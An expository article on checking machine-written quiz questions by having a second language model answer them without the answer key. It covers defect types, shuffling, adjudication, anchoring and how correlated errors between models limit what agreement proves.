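# Checking machine-written quiz questions by having a second language model answer them without the answer key

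## What the check does and which defects it looks for

One language model writes a quiz question and records an answer. To check the question, a second model answers it without seeing the recorded answer. The question stays in the quiz if the two answers match, and is removed or reviewed by a person if they differ. Most of the method's appeal is that it doesn't need a person who already knows the answers, since a model can write questions much faster than anyone can read them.

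The check descends from round-trip consistency, a filter for training data. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) took a short phrase from a passage, had one model write a question with that phrase as its answer, and kept the question only if another model, given the passage, picked out the same phrase. Their answering model was trained to find answers in a text it was given, whereas a general-purpose model today may have to answer from what it learned in training.

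### One item, from writing to removal

Suppose a model writes this arithmetic question for a quiz: "A shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before the discount?" The options are (A) $96, (B) $100, (C) $104 and (D) $120. The model records A as the correct answer because it added 20% of $80, or $16, to the sale price. But the discount was 20% of the original price, so $80 is 80% of that price, and the correct answer is B, $100.

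An item consists of a question, its options and the recorded answer, which is called the key. The model that wrote the item is the teacher, and the model that answers it without seeing the key is the student. The name "student" is slightly misleading, because this model is there to check the item and is not being taught or tested.

The student gets the question and the four options, divides 80 by 0.8 and answers B. A short program compares B with the key, finds a mismatch and deletes the item. It does this because the two models disagree, without establishing that the key is wrong or that B is right. Some quiz makers prefer adjudication, in which a person or a third model reviews the items where teacher and student disagree. Adjudication would have kept the shirt question, which only needs a new key.

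The student in this example sees neither the key nor the teacher's reasoning. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind on maths problems in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*. One model altered an existing problem, and two others each had to solve the new version without seeing the original, a suggested strategy or the answer. The researchers discarded the problem if a solver called it ill-posed, gave a different answer or reported a confidence below 0.6.

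When a model reviews questions, it can often see the answer key. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system that writes English questions for American schools. The same model then reviews each question in the same conversation, where it can see the draft and the reasoning behind it. The model is told to attack the draft and may well find faults, but when it approves a key, it has not produced a second answer to compare with that key.

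### Four kinds of defect

The shirt item has a wrong key. Small changes to it produce the other defects:

- Wrong key: the item has a correct answer, $100, but the key is $96.
- Unanswerable: the question leaves out the size of the discount, so nobody can work out the original price.
- Ambiguous: option D becomes "a quarter more than the sale price", which is also $100, so two options are right.
- Surface cue: option B becomes "$100, because the sale price is 80% of the original price" while the others stay bare numbers, and a reader can pick it out without doing any arithmetic.

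An item also counts as unanswerable if its premise is false or if none of its options is right.

*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) reports similar defects in real questions, which Google's Gemini models wrote for two data science courses at Drexel University. About two thirds of the generated questions did not meet the researchers' objectives. One question asked for part of a three-by-three grid of numbers, and none of its four options was correct. Another asked for the cost function used in training logistic regression and offered both "log likelihood function" and "cross-entropy function", which are both defensible answers. A third question had a correct option 36 words long and wrong options of three to five words.

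Trying to improve a test can also introduce ambiguity. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used test for language models, includes extra wrong options written by models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an MMLU-Pro question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", but one of the added options, "does not change", means the same thing.

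*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), in which models write whole tests and other models take them, divides defects in nearly the same way. Its quality judge, also a model, labels each item as incorrectly keyed, not well posed, ambiguous or clean. The judge has no label for surface cues, which blind answering also largely misses.

An answering model that is competent in the subject will usually give an answer that differs from a wrong key. On an unanswerable item, it has no particular reason to choose the key, though if it must pick one of four options it will sometimes do so by luck. It may also fill in missing information the same way the question-writing model did, for instance by assuming that an unstated discount is 20%. If an item is ambiguous and the model has to choose between two good options, only one of which is the key, the result is closer to a coin toss. It therefore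 helps to let the model report problems with an item. The procedure in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) rejects an item when the checking model's answer contradicts the key, and also when that model reports that several incompatible answers are possible.

A surface cue has the opposite effect. It leads the student to the key, so the answers match and the item stays. This can let through items that are too easy, and also items whose key is wrong. A teacher might make its favoured option longer even when that option is wrong, and a student that followed the cue would then confirm the wrong key.

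Finding items whose options reveal the answer requires a different experiment, in which the model sees the options but not the question. Confusingly, some researchers call this "blind" too. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) started with 11,990 items from a state-published judicial examination and dropped those that one model could answer with the question hidden. That model scored 20.4% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, still scored 51.5% on them.

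A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may be using knowledge of the subject rather than surface cues, which require none. For example, a model that knows the law may recognise the one option that reads like real law. Balepur and colleagues tried to separate these cases by asking models to guess the hidden question from the options. If the guess matched the real question, they did not count the item as having a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, this cut the apparent share of items with shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

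### What a match leaves open

An item is either sound or defective, and the student's answer either matches the key or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Student's answer matches the key | Student's answer differs from the key |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound item** | Correct acceptance: a good item stays | False rejection: a good item goes |
| **Defective item** | Missed defect: a bad item stays | Caught defect: a bad item goes |

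The shirt question can produce any of the four outcomes. If the key is $96 and the student answers $100, the item is a caught defect. If the student repeats the teacher's mistake of adding 20% to the sale price and also answers $96, the item is a missed defect caused by a shared error. If the key is corrected to $100, the result is a correct acceptance when the student answers $100 and a false rejection when the student mistakenly answers $96.

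Whoever runs the check can see which column an item falls in but not which row, because the check measures only whether the answers agree, not whether they are right. Missed defects therefore look the same as correct acceptances, and false rejections look the same as caught defects. Repeating the same comparison will not separate them. Doing so requires other evidence about which answers are right. Without that evidence, any inference from agreement to correctness depends on assumptions about how often each model errs and how often they err together.

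The right-hand column is the easier one to investigate, because the mismatch at least tells people where to look. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning in language models, the researchers had 73 multiple-choice questions from existing exams. They flagged every question on which no model, or only one, had matched the key, and then went back to the original exam materials. Two keys turned out to be wrong, both in a high-school exam. One recorded "neither type of inference" where the answer was "population inference". The other flagged questions were hard, or depended on an image, or referred to other questions that the models had not seen. Automatic deletion would have removed all of them along with the two bad keys. (The last group is a slightly awkward case for the table, since those questions are sound on the exam paper and unanswerable in the form the models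 received.)

When the second model's answer matches the key, nothing prompts anyone to review the question. *MathDuels* (2026) describes a contest in which models write maths problems for one another, and a further model re-examines the key only when at least one solver's answer differs from it. This is a sensible use of effort, but a wrong key that every solver reproduces is never reviewed.

The defect rate that matters to a quiz's users is the residual rate, the share of kept items that are still defective. Measuring it requires people to read items that passed the check. Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* for Campus AI, an app that generates exercises from material students upload. A panel of models rejects about 36% of the exercises. Eight schoolteachers rated 446 that had passed and marked 2.2%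 as incorrect, 3.6% as having several valid answers and 5.6% as confusing. These ratings give an idea of how many defects the panel missed, but not of how many rejected exercises were fine. The panel judges exercises rather than answering them blind, but the same limit applies to a blind-answering check if people read only the items that pass.

### Who runs the check, and what an error costs them

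Makers of tests for AI models use blind answering to check items before release or after a repair. For *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand industrial machinery, an independent solver answered 20 items without seeing the stored answers and matched 19 of them. The test makers annotated the remaining item.

For these people, a missed defect spoils a measurement. If a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Balepur and colleagues ran ten models on twelve tests and found average accuracy of 75% on items that broke at least two of 19 question-writing rules, against 83% on the rest. When they dropped the badly written items, some models moved two places in the ranking. Only part of the accuracy gap can come from the four defects above, because the rules also cover matters of style, such as putting numerical options in order. Difficulty can also be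 a misleading measure of a test's quality, because broken items can make a test harder. Zheng and colleagues compared six models as test writers and found that those with more invalid items also tended to write tests that separated strong models from weak ones less well. Some of the difficulty of those tests came from the broken items. The correlation was −0.62, but with only six models it is weak evidence on its own. False rejections hurt test makers too, because the items a student gets wrong are often the hard ones.

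Makers of training data use matching answers to decide which questions to train on. *REDSearcher* (2026), a system for training search agents, keeps a question if at least one of several attempts by a strong agent reaches the recorded answer, and discards it if the agent finds a valid alternative answer. *S³-R1* (2026) keeps a question if two separately obtained answers overlap enough in their wording. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that match the key, so if the key is wrong, a wrong answer is rewarded, possibly many times.

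Studies disagree about how much wrong answers in the training data harm a model. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a maths model on growing shares of wrong answers and found that the loss of accuracy rose from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all were. They also found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers in an earlier dataset were correct, which had made training look more tolerant of errors than it was. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models with a lot of earlier training in a subject tolerated wrong answers fairly well, while models with less, such as Llama models on maths and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got clearly worse once half the answers were wrong. Either way, a developer who can easily generate new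 questions can accept losing some sound ones, provided the check does not mainly remove the questions worth learning from.

Wrong keys cause a different problem for educators, because their quiz takers may believe them. In the Drexel courses, An and colleagues gave their classes immediate feedback on each attempt. A wrong key could have led students who understood the lecture to think they had not, so the instructors checked every question by hand. That safeguard is missing when learners generate the questions themselves. According to *Prompting the Question*, medical students increasingly ask ChatGPT for practice questions without giving it any source material, and the quality of their practice affects how well they prepare for their board examinations. False rejections matter much less in a classroom. The Drexel instructors typically generated at least fifteen questions to get five good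 ones for each stretch of lecture, so they could easily have spared a sound question that an overly strict check rejected.

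## How the check is run, and why the key is hidden

Anyone who sets up a blind-answering check has to make several choices, and each one affects which items survive. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Store the key separately, and delete it from the item along with any explanation the teacher wrote.
2. Shuffle the options and record where the keyed one ends up.
3. Decide whether the student sees the passage that the question came from.
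4. Add a way out, such as an extra option reading "none of these" or permission to reply "cannot be answered".
5. Ask the student for one answer or several, each in a new conversation.
6. Compare the student's answers with the key.
7. Keep the item if they match. If they don't, remove it or send it to adjudication.

For the shirt question, the student would get the four prices in a new order and a fifth option, "none of these", but not the teacher's working. The check leaves out the working because an explanation can reveal the key without stating it. A student that reads "add 20% of the sale price" will probably get $96 too.

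### Shuffled options and a way out

Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list of options. If a teacher usually puts the key second, and an unsure student usually picks the second option, their answers will match for a reason unrelated to the question. Shuffling the options removes this cause of agreement.

Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2026) shuffled the answer options in *Generate-Then-Validate* to counter this habit. They had Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, write multiple-choice questions on environmental science and then answer each one without its recorded answer. Shuffling causes problems when options refer to one another, but an earlier filter had already removed questions with options such as "all of the above" or options that began with "both".

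The filter had also removed "none of the above", on the grounds that test-takers know it is usually the right choice. For the check, the researchers added it back to every question so that Phi-2 wouldn't have to guess when all the original options were wrong. They then measured the probability that Phi-2 gave each option, and kept a question only if one of the original options got more than 90%. Their example prompt, a question about which factor contributes most to the degradation of mangroves, would fail, because Phi-2 gave 28% to climate change, 24% to urbanization, 20% to overfishing, 15% to "none of the above" and 13% to pollution.

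As published, the rule requires only a confident choice. The researchers evidently meant that choice to match the key, but a program that followed the rule literally would keep a question on which Phi-2 had confidently switched to a different answer. The extra option also failed to catch every flawed question. When seven science teachers later answered 64 of the surviving questions, a majority chose "none of the above" on one of them.

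Open questions have no list of options to extend, so the student model needs another way to flag a question as unanswerable. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a public competition in which models acted as teachers, students and evaluators. The organisers' own student model had to attempt every question and also state, in a separate true-or-false field, whether the passage could answer it. This usefully yields both an answer to compare and a warning, but the wording of the instruction matters. The organisers' instruction told the model to call a question unanswerable only if the passage held no relevant information at all. Under that rule, the shirt question without its discount would count as answerable, because the sale price is relevant.

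### With or without the source text

When a language model writes quiz questions from a passage, the second model can answer them with or without seeing the passage. If it sees the passage, an answer that matches the key suggests that the passage supports the key, but the check won't catch errors in the passage, because both models will copy them. If it doesn't see the passage, a match suggests that general knowledge or the answer options are enough to find the key. A sound question about a detail that appears only in the passage will probably fail this version of the check.

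Testa, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *SLU-2K*, used both versions, and wanted opposite results from them. Their test measures whether automatic translations of sign language keep the meaning of the signed sentence. Each question therefore had to be hard without that sentence and answerable with it. They built the items as follows:

1. A model, DeepSeek-Chat-V3.2, reads the written version of a signed sentence and produces a question, the correct answer and four wrong ones.
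2. The same model sees the question and options without the sentence. If it picks the key, the question is too easy, and it gets new wrong options and a second test. A question that fails again is out.
3. A second model, GPT-5.1, repeats the test without the sentence, and the question stays only if GPT-5.1 also fails to find the key.
4. DeepSeek answers once more, this time with the sentence. The question stays only if it now picks the key.

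The researchers generated 2,294 questions from a collection of weather forecasts. Of these, 1,471 passed the first test, and another 424 were kept after getting new wrong options. The last two steps reduced the total to 1,373. A second collection, with more varied sentences, went from 1,743 questions to 977. In both collections, the last two steps removed roughly a quarter of the questions that reached them.

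This design is good at removing questions that anyone could guess, but much weaker against wrong keys. In the second and third steps, an answer that matches the key counts against the item, so a wrong key helps an item pass. A capable model won't choose the wrong key, which makes the question look hard. Only the fourth step can catch the error, and it uses the same model that wrote the item. GPT-5.1 never sees the sentence, so it can't be used to check the key. Having it also answer with the sentence would have been an easy improvement. The tests without the sentence are also somewhat noisy, since a model that guesses among five options will hit the key a fifth of the time. Twenty annotators rated more than 20% of the final questions, and average quality was 4.69 out of 5 for one collection and 4.80 for the other. Those ratings make a large number of wrong keys unlikely, but an average doesn't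 show what share of the keys are wrong.

The student may ignore the passage it is given. Šindelář and Bojar paired a text about the election committee of the Czech Pirate Party with a question about how bacteria produce human insulin. One student model ignored the text and gave a textbook account of insulin production, and an evaluator model scored this answer 95 out of 100. If the teacher had also written the key from general knowledge, an answer like that could match it, and the filter would keep a question that the passage cannot answer.

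### One answer or several

A single answer may be a slip. If a student answers the same item five times and matches the key four times, the fifth answer is probably a slip. Five different answers suggest that the item is vague or too hard for the student.

The probabilities that Wei and colleagues read off provide similar information in one pass, because they show roughly how often Phi-2 would choose each option if asked repeatedly. Raising the required probability from nothing to 95% cut the number of questions by about half, from 6,043 to about 2,856. Over the same range, agreement between Phi-2's answers and those of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.67 to 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so confidence is a useful signal.

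However, a model can be confident and wrong. On the 64 questions that the teachers answered, Phi-2 differed from the teachers' majority on six and Gemini on seven. The two models gave the same wrong answer on four questions, so if Gemini had been the student in this check, it would have flagged only two of Phi-2's six errors. These numbers are small, but all 64 questions had already passed a strict confidence test, and asking Phi-2 again would probably not have exposed the four shared errors.

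Repeated attempts can also measure difficulty. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes data-analysis tasks for scientific agents, which are models that can open files and run code. An agent attempts each task three times without the reference answer. A judge model then sees the reference answer, the three attempts and the record of how the agent worked, and rates verifiability and difficulty separately. A task is verifiable if the question and data support a single definite answer. It is easy if all the attempts match the reference answer, moderate if some do and hard if none do. The system revises any task that isn't both verifiable and hard, for up to ten rounds.

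This test is meant to stretch the best agents, so the goal is a question on which the agent's answer differs from the reference answer in all three attempts. Most quizzes would delete such a question. In one task, the agent had to count molecules by the short sequence tags attached to them. The first version was straightforward, but the revised version added reading errors to the tags. In all three attempts, the agent wrongly counted misread tags as separate molecules, while the reference answer was correct.

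A wrong reference answer also produces three mismatches. A system that keeps revising tasks until every attempt fails will therefore tend to collect tasks with wrong answers unless the judge removes them, and in this system the same model writes, attempts and judges each task. Rating verifiability separately from difficulty is the right idea, but it makes the system depend heavily on that one rating. Two models later scored the finished tasks for verifiability. In computational biology and clinical imaging, the finished tasks scored higher than the human-made tasks that had served as examples. In materials science they scored lower (3.5 and 3.9 out of 5, depending on which model wrote them, against 4.8 for the human-made tasks).

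Newer models provide a better test of the reference answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% on tasks it had written, while its successor, Claude Opus 5, scored 82% on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79% on its own tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 94% on them. Answers had to match exactly, so a stronger model would be unlikely to reach so many of the reference answers if they were wrong. The tasks that the newer models still fail could be hard or broken, and the scores don't show which. The average cost per task ranged from $22 to $114, depending on the field and the model, and most of the money went on building the tasks and attempting them.

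### Comparing answers and settling disagreements

With multiple-choice items, a program can undo the shuffle and compare letters. Free-text answers are harder to compare, because "12 kilometres" and "12,000 m" should match. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying the exact answer format in each question. In *MathDuels*, the contest in which models write maths problems for one another, software checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. Measuring word overlap works on any text but is crude. Šindelář and Bojar found that some answers to deliberately corrupted questions scored well just because they shared words with the reference answer.

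Another model can also do the matching. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about medical images and gave a judge model the question, the reference answer and the new answer, but not the image. An expert who repeated 100 of these comparisons agreed with the judge on 98. The judge is given the key, but it only decides whether two phrases mean the same thing, so a wrong key can't mislead it much. The check will reject sound questions over differences in wording if the comparison is too strict, and miss wrong keys if it is too loose.

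In MathDuels, a verifier model adjudicates any mismatch. It receives the problem, the author's key and each distinct solver answer with its reasoning. It first decides whether the problem has a unique, well-defined answer. If not, the problem is discarded. Otherwise, the verifier picks the correct answer from the candidates, and that becomes the key.

One of the rescued problems, written by the model Kimi K2.5, was to count the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 that contain no two members differing by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Kimi's key was 199, but most solvers found the correct answer, 98. Deleting the problem would have thrown out a good question because of a wrong key. In all, the verifier dropped only 11 of 570 problems.

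The rule has some weaknesses. The verifier never checked about 39% of the retained problems, because every solver's answer matched the key. It also has to choose among the answers already given, so it can't pick a correct one if they are all wrong. The verifier, GPT-5.4, was also one of the solvers, so it sometimes had to choose between its own earlier answer and another solver's.

### What a visible key does to the checker

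Instead of having the student answer blind, one could show it the question and the key and ask whether the key is right. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, an advantage that blind answering gives up. For example, to test the key of $96 in the shirt question, a model only has to take 20% off, which gives $76.80 instead of the sale price of $80. It can then reject the key without working backwards from the sale price.

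A model that sees the key can approve it without testing it. Seeing an answer beforehand also tends to bias judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, measured a similar pull, although their models marked answers rather than audited keys. Five models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 1,151 answers that the older GPT-3.5 had given to school and textbook physics questions. The models marked these answers under three conditions: with no solution, with the official solution, and with a false one. The researchers made the false solutions by having a model corrupt the official answers, for instance by flipping a sign or doubling the main number. Three human markers provided marks for comparison.

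When the five models were shown no solution, the average of their marks was off by 12.7% of the marks available. The official solution cut this error to 8.3%, and the false one raised it to 31.6%. The false solution distorted marks most when the answer was correct. On the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, individual models' errors ranged from about 29% to 60% with the false solution, compared with 4% to 12% in the other two conditions, because the models marked down correct physics that disagreed with the false solution.

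The models deferred to the key partly because they were following instructions. They were told to compare each answer with the supplied solution and to be strict about giving credit, though they could also credit a clearly correct alternative method. They were not asked whether the solution itself was right, and they had to return a mark without writing out any reasoning, which left them little room to rework the problem. The experiment therefore probably overstates how far a model would defer if its only task were to find faults in the key.

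Showing the key would cause extra errors only on items with wrong keys, but those are the items the check is meant to find. It could still lower the average marking error, because a correct solution did help and most keys are correct. On these figures, the average would fall as long as fewer than about 19% of solutions were wrong.

Judges that see an answer may also pay too little attention to whether it fits the question. Šindelář and Bojar gave three evaluator models a passage, a question and an answer, and had them score the answer from 0 to 100. They then garbled the question-answer pairs by shuffling words, inserting random text or matching questions with answers to other questions. The scores should have dropped close to zero. Across three sets of garbled pairs, the average score from Gemma-3-27b fell from 83 to between 33 and 67, and the average from GPT-4.1-nano fell from 66 to between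 13 and 49. The average from Mistral-7b fell only from 62 to between 55 and 59.

Some high scores were fair, because a few answers correctly stated that the passage had nothing to do with the question. The models were also small, even by the standards of 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often a leading model would make the same mistake today. They do illustrate an advantage of blind answering that doesn't depend on model size. The student has to produce its own answer, which is unlikely to match the key if the question is garbled, whereas a judge can approve nonsense by returning a high number.

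### When hiding the answer is not enough

Jin and colleagues directly compared checking with the earlier answer hidden and with it visible, and their results raise doubts about blind answering. Six small models that can read images first answered questions about medical scans and slides. Each model then checked its own answers in a new conversation, using several methods. In one, it saw its earlier answer and judged it. In another, it solved the question again without seeing its earlier answer, and the researchers compared the two answers.

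Hiding the answer rarely corrected a mistake. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same as the first or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. The researchers also rescored 1,503 of the wrong answers along with the second attempts, and only 125 of the second attempts (8.3%) were correct.

The hidden version was a worse filter than showing the model its answer. The table gives averages over the six models and five sets of questions. The last column is calculated from the researchers' published error rates and accuracies.

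| How the model checks an answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the answer in view | 73% | 16% |
| Solves again with the answer hidden, then compares | 90% | 5% |
| Notes what the image shows, then judges the answer | 59% | 26% |
| Tests one visible difference between the answer and a rival | 40% | 38% |

Having the models solve the questions again passed nearly every answer, right or wrong, because they mostly repeated their earlier answers. Anchoring can't explain this, since the models couldn't see those answers. A model that misreads a scan once will usually misread it again, even when its first reading is hidden.

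This is a harsher test than a real blind-answering check would face, because the same model did both jobs. Jin and colleagues also had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had produced them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjustment for how lenient the model was in general. The models could see the answers they were judging, so the experiment doesn't show how well a different model would answer blind, but it is a good reason to have one model write the questions and another answer them. How much that helps depends on how often different models make the same mistake.

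The third method in the table is a compromise in which the model first writes down what it sees without knowing the proposed answer, then judges that answer against its notes. A quiz maker could do the same by collecting the checking model's answer before revealing the key.

In the fourth method, which the researchers designed, the model solves the question again to get a rival answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. If one answer puts a lesion on the left and the other on the right, the question is which side it is on. The model answers this in a new conversation, from the image alone, and that observation decides whether the original answer stands. The rival answer only determines what to look at and doesn't count as a vote. This method accepted far fewer wrong answers than any other, but it rejected 38% of the correct ones. That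 trade-off might suit a developer with questions to spare, but probably not one with a small set of hard items, unless a person reviews the rejects.

Stronger models may do better at handling answers they can see. *MathDuels* tested its verifier by repeating the checks on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a problem in 97.5% of cases. When both kept a problem, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time, differing on only two problems. The researchers worked through those two by hand and found that each model had been wrong once. Both errors disappeared when each model made two more attempts and its most common answer was used.

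This is mainly evidence that the two verifiers agree, since the researchers describe checking by hand only the two problems on which the verifiers' answers differed. They would have missed any wrong answer that both verifiers chose. There is still some reason to expect better judgement here than in the physics study, because the MathDuels verifier is given several competing answers with the reasoning behind each, and can compare the key with them as one more candidate. Those competing answers exist only because the solvers worked without the key. A quiz maker using a strong judge this way should therefore collect the blind answers first and show the key only at adjudication.

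## What agreement between two models proves

When the student's answer matches the key, the item is usually more likely to be sound than it was before the check. How much more likely depends on three quantities: the share of items that were defective to begin with (d), the student's accuracy on sound items (a), and the chance that the student reproduces the key of a defective item (m). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

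residual defect rate = d × m / (d × m + (1 − d) × a)

The numerator is the share of all items that are defective and pass the check, and the denominator is the share of all items that pass. Equivalently, a match multiplies the odds that an item is sound by a/m. If the student reproduces 90% of good keys and 10% of bad ones, a match makes the odds nine times higher. If it reproduces both equally often, a match leaves the odds unchanged.

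A quiz maker can estimate d by having people read some of the teacher's raw items, and a by testing the student on similar questions with trusted answers. The hard one is m. On a wrong-key item, the student has to get the question wrong and also has to choose the particular wrong answer in the key:

m for wrong-key items = chance that the student is also wrong × chance that it gives the same wrong answer

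An unanswerable item has no right answer to miss, so there m is just how often the student lands on the key.

### A worked example

Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 four-option items, of which 850 are sound, 100 have a wrong key and 50 are unanswerable. The student answers 90% of the sound items correctly, so 765 of them pass the check.

If errors are independent, the student gets 10% of the wrong-key items wrong, the same rate as on other items, and picks at random among the three wrong options. It therefore matches the wrong key on about one in 30 of these items. On unanswerable items, it guesses among four options and matches the key a quarter of the time.

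Now suppose that the questions that mislead the teacher tend to mislead the student too. The student gets half of the wrong-key items wrong, and in 60% of those cases it gives the answer in the key. It also matches the key on 54% of the unanswerable items. (The half is an assumption, but the 60% comes from comparisons of different models' wrong answers and the 54% from an experiment with unanswerable questions.)

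| | Written | Kept, independent errors | Kept, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 850 | 765 | 765 |
| Wrong key | 100 | 3.3 | 30 |
| Unanswerable | 50 | 12.5 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 781 | 822 |
| Defective share | 15% | 2.0% | 6.9% |

The second student matched the key on 82% of items, compared with 78% for the first, but the share of defects among the kept items more than tripled. Anyone choosing between them by agreement rate would pick the worse one. A match from the first student multiplies the odds that an item is sound by about 8.5, while a match from the second multiplies them by only about 2.4.

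If the two models' errors in this example are independent, nearly four fifths of the remaining defects are unanswerable items, which a "none of these" option could catch. If the errors are shared, raising the student's accuracy on sound items from 90% to 95% keeps about 42 more good questions but only lowers the residual defect rate from 6.9% to 6.6%. Halving the number of defects the teacher writes would lower the rate to 3.3%.

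### How far two models' errors can overlap

Some systems assume that two models' errors are independent. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for labelling historical documents that accepts a label without human review if two models both produce it. The justification is that if the models fail independently, they will both be wrong no more often than the product of their error rates.

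Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. They had pairs of models judge the same claims as true or false, and looked at how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the joint error rate is:

p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Even without knowing ρ, one can limit the total with the Fréchet bounds:

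max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ joint error ≤ min(p1, p2)

The share of questions that both models get wrong can be no larger than the more accurate model's error rate. The models are certain to share some errors only if their error rates add up to more than 100%, because there are then too many errors to all fall on different questions.

Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.5% of false claims, but the true figure could be as high as 5% without either model being less accurate. Even a modest correlation of 0.25, about the average the researchers measured between models' text answers, raises the figure to 2.1% under the formula.

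Both terms matter in practice. In one of their comparisons, two models' text answers jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims, of which the independent term contributed 9.3 points and the correlation term 4.0. Choosing a more accurate student may therefore help more than choosing one that makes different mistakes. (These models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so they made more errors than a current model working through a problem would.)

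When two models both misjudge a true-or-false claim, they always give the same wrong answer. With four options, their wrong answers may differ, so the joint error rate is only an upper limit on the rate of shared errors. In the worked example, assuming that the student misses half of the wrong-key items implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the two models' errors across the 950 items that have an answer. The chance that both models give the same wrong answer has to be estimated separately.

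### Options, free text and repeated answers

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model of that chance. It treats a judge without an answer key as an implicit re-solver, which decides whether an answer is right by working out its own and comparing the two. The paper's model describes judges that can see the answer under review, but it fits a blind student even better, because the student actually solves the question again.

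Suppose the student solves a share c of questions with k options, and its errors fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong ones. It then matches a right key with probability c and a wrong key with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). For a student that is right 90% of the time, and that guesses at random on unanswerable items, the worked example with independent errors changes as follows:

| Options | Matches a wrong key | Matches the key of an unanswerable item | Residual defect rate |
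|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Free text | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

With free-text answers, two independent errors will hardly ever produce the same words or number. Errors with a common cause still can, such as when both models assume the same unstated discount.

Under this model, a match counts in favour of the key only if c is greater than 1/k, meaning that the student does better than guessing. Even a student that beats guessing overall may match bad keys as often as good ones if it tends to choose the same wrong answers as the teacher.

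Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet as the judge. It solved 27% of research mathematics questions with five options, where guessing would get 20%. Its verdicts on these questions were useless, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong answers. On free-text factual questions, it solved 57% and its verdicts scored 0.74, a little below the predicted ceiling of 0.78.

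They also found that published accuracy figures can be a poor guide to c. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, Sonnet's accuracy was 84% on the questions it answered, but 63% when they counted unfinished attempts as failures. The lower figure is the relevant one for a blind check, because an unfinished attempt gives no answer that could match the key.

The model's weak point is its assumption that wrong answers spread evenly. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four language models from different companies solve the same questions separately and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, although the models' most common answer was often wrong. It happened on 3.0% of GPQA Diamond questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions,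 most of which have ten options.

How often models choose the same wrong answer seems to depend on how many options are tempting. Ten options should produce far fewer of these coincidences than four if errors spread evenly, but adding eight implausible options to a question with one tempting wrong answer does little to reduce them. Some of the MMLU-Pro cases may also be errors in the answer key, since four models that agree on the right answer are marked wrong whenever the key is wrong.

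The reliability of agreement also varies widely by subject in Liu's figures. When all four models gave the same answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of competition maths problems, 77% on GPQA Diamond and 70% on MMLU-Pro. A quiz maker who applied the maths figure to science questions would greatly overestimate how often agreed answers are right.

Asking one model several times gives weaker evidence than asking several models, because one model's answers are more likely to be wrong together. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different families. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to each question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers were the same in 77% of the sets, and in 48% of those sets the common answer was wrong. Newer models answer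 more questions correctly, but for any model, repetition measures how likely it is to give an answer, not whether that answer is correct.

The meaning of such percentages also depends on the number of possible answers. With four options, the most common answer gets at least a quarter of the votes even if the model guesses every time. An AIME problem has a thousand possible answers, and random guesses would almost never concentrate on one of them, so even moderate agreement means the model is not guessing at random, though its reasoning may be wrong.

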